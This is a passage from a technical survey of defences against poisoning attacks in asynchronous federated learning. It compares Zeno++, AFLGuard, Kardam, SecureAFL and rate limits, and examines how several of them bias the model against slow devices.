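Here $\gamma$ is the step size, $\rho$ penalises large updates and $\epsilon$ sets the tolerance. Because $g$ and $v$ have equal length, the test mainly checks whether they point in roughly the same direction. It becomes lenient as $v$ shrinks. With the paper's settings, the server would accept even an exactly reversed gradient once $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, though the rescaling keeps the resulting step small.

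Zeno++ sets no limit on the number of attackers and works without identifying who sent an update. Xie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 2,500 server images. When eight clients sent gradients that were reversed and multiplied by ten, the model still made reasonable progress and did better than one trained on the server's images alone. However, the server rejected about half of the honest gradients, even though all clients held similar data.

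Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose *AFLGuard*, in which the server compares each client's update with one it computes from trusted data. They report that the method withstands both existing attacks and attacks adapted to it. The PoiSAFL attack later did considerable damage even though the trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. When the attackers knew that the server used AFLGuard, the loss rose to 38 points on clothing and 25 on photographs.

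### Rate limits per identity

A limit of one update per client per hour would reduce the five attackers' share from 50 of 145 updates to 5 of 100. As with a limit on participation in rounds, attackers can get around it by registering more identities (ten identities each would restore the 50 of 145) or by saving their turns for the same buffer. The limit also slows down fast honest clients.

Kardam, a defence from 2018, similarly assumes that if it allows for $q$ attackers, any $2q+1$ updates in a row include at least $q+1$ honest ones. When Xie and colleagues tested Kardam without enforcing this condition, it rejected all malicious gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones.

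Pang and colleagues suggest that the server randomly select some updates from each level of staleness. In their setting, taking equal numbers from all six levels would cut the attackers' share from 38% to about 10%, as long as the attackers kept uploading at the lowest level. But the server would use only about 8 of the 32 updates that arrive in each interval. They did not test this method, and they warn that it could considerably reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

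### Defences from 2024 to 2026

Several newer defences need no trusted data. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) adapts the clustering used in FLAME to updates that arrive at different times. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, object that its server still has to wait for a batch of updates. Their method filters each update as it arrives. The server divides the difference between a client's new update and its previous one by the difference between the model versions the client used for them. It discards the update if this ratio is unusual compared with past ratios. It then estimates all the other clients' updates from their histories and takes a median of the received and estimated updates.

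This median counts each client once, so the five fast attackers would again count for 5%. The filter adds less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who always sends the same bad vector has a ratio of zero, the smoothest possible. Gao and colleagues report that *SecureAFL* withstood ten attacks on five data sets, including when a high share of clients were malicious. PoiSAFL was probably not one of the ten, since the paper lists it as a defence.

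Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences in devices and data undermine both comparisons between models and checks on a client's consistency over time. *SecureAFL* relies on such consistency checks. *FedHAN* (2025) addresses the need to repair the model, which may already be badly damaged by the time the server identifies the attackers.

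### Which defences bring back the bias against slow devices

In the two-group example, suppose group A's devices are faster and send four updates for each one from group B. Weighting every update equally again gives 0.2 instead of 0.5. Discounting stale updates makes this worse. If group B's updates are four times as stale, they get about half the weight of group A's, and the model settles near 0.11. A strict maximum age stops attackers from holding updates back indefinitely, but it can also exclude the slowest devices.

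Dahan and Levy's weighting also favours fast clients. Group A would have 80% of the weight, so a weighted median would move the model to 0. Dahan and Levy avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that all clients have the same kind of data. Checks against server data don't penalise slowness directly, but a stale update is more likely to point in the wrong direction and fail.

Rate limits and *SecureAFL*'s median counter the bias by making clients' contributions more equal. Both depend on lasting identities that are hard to obtain, and *SecureAFL* also needs good estimates for clients that have not sent an update in a long time.
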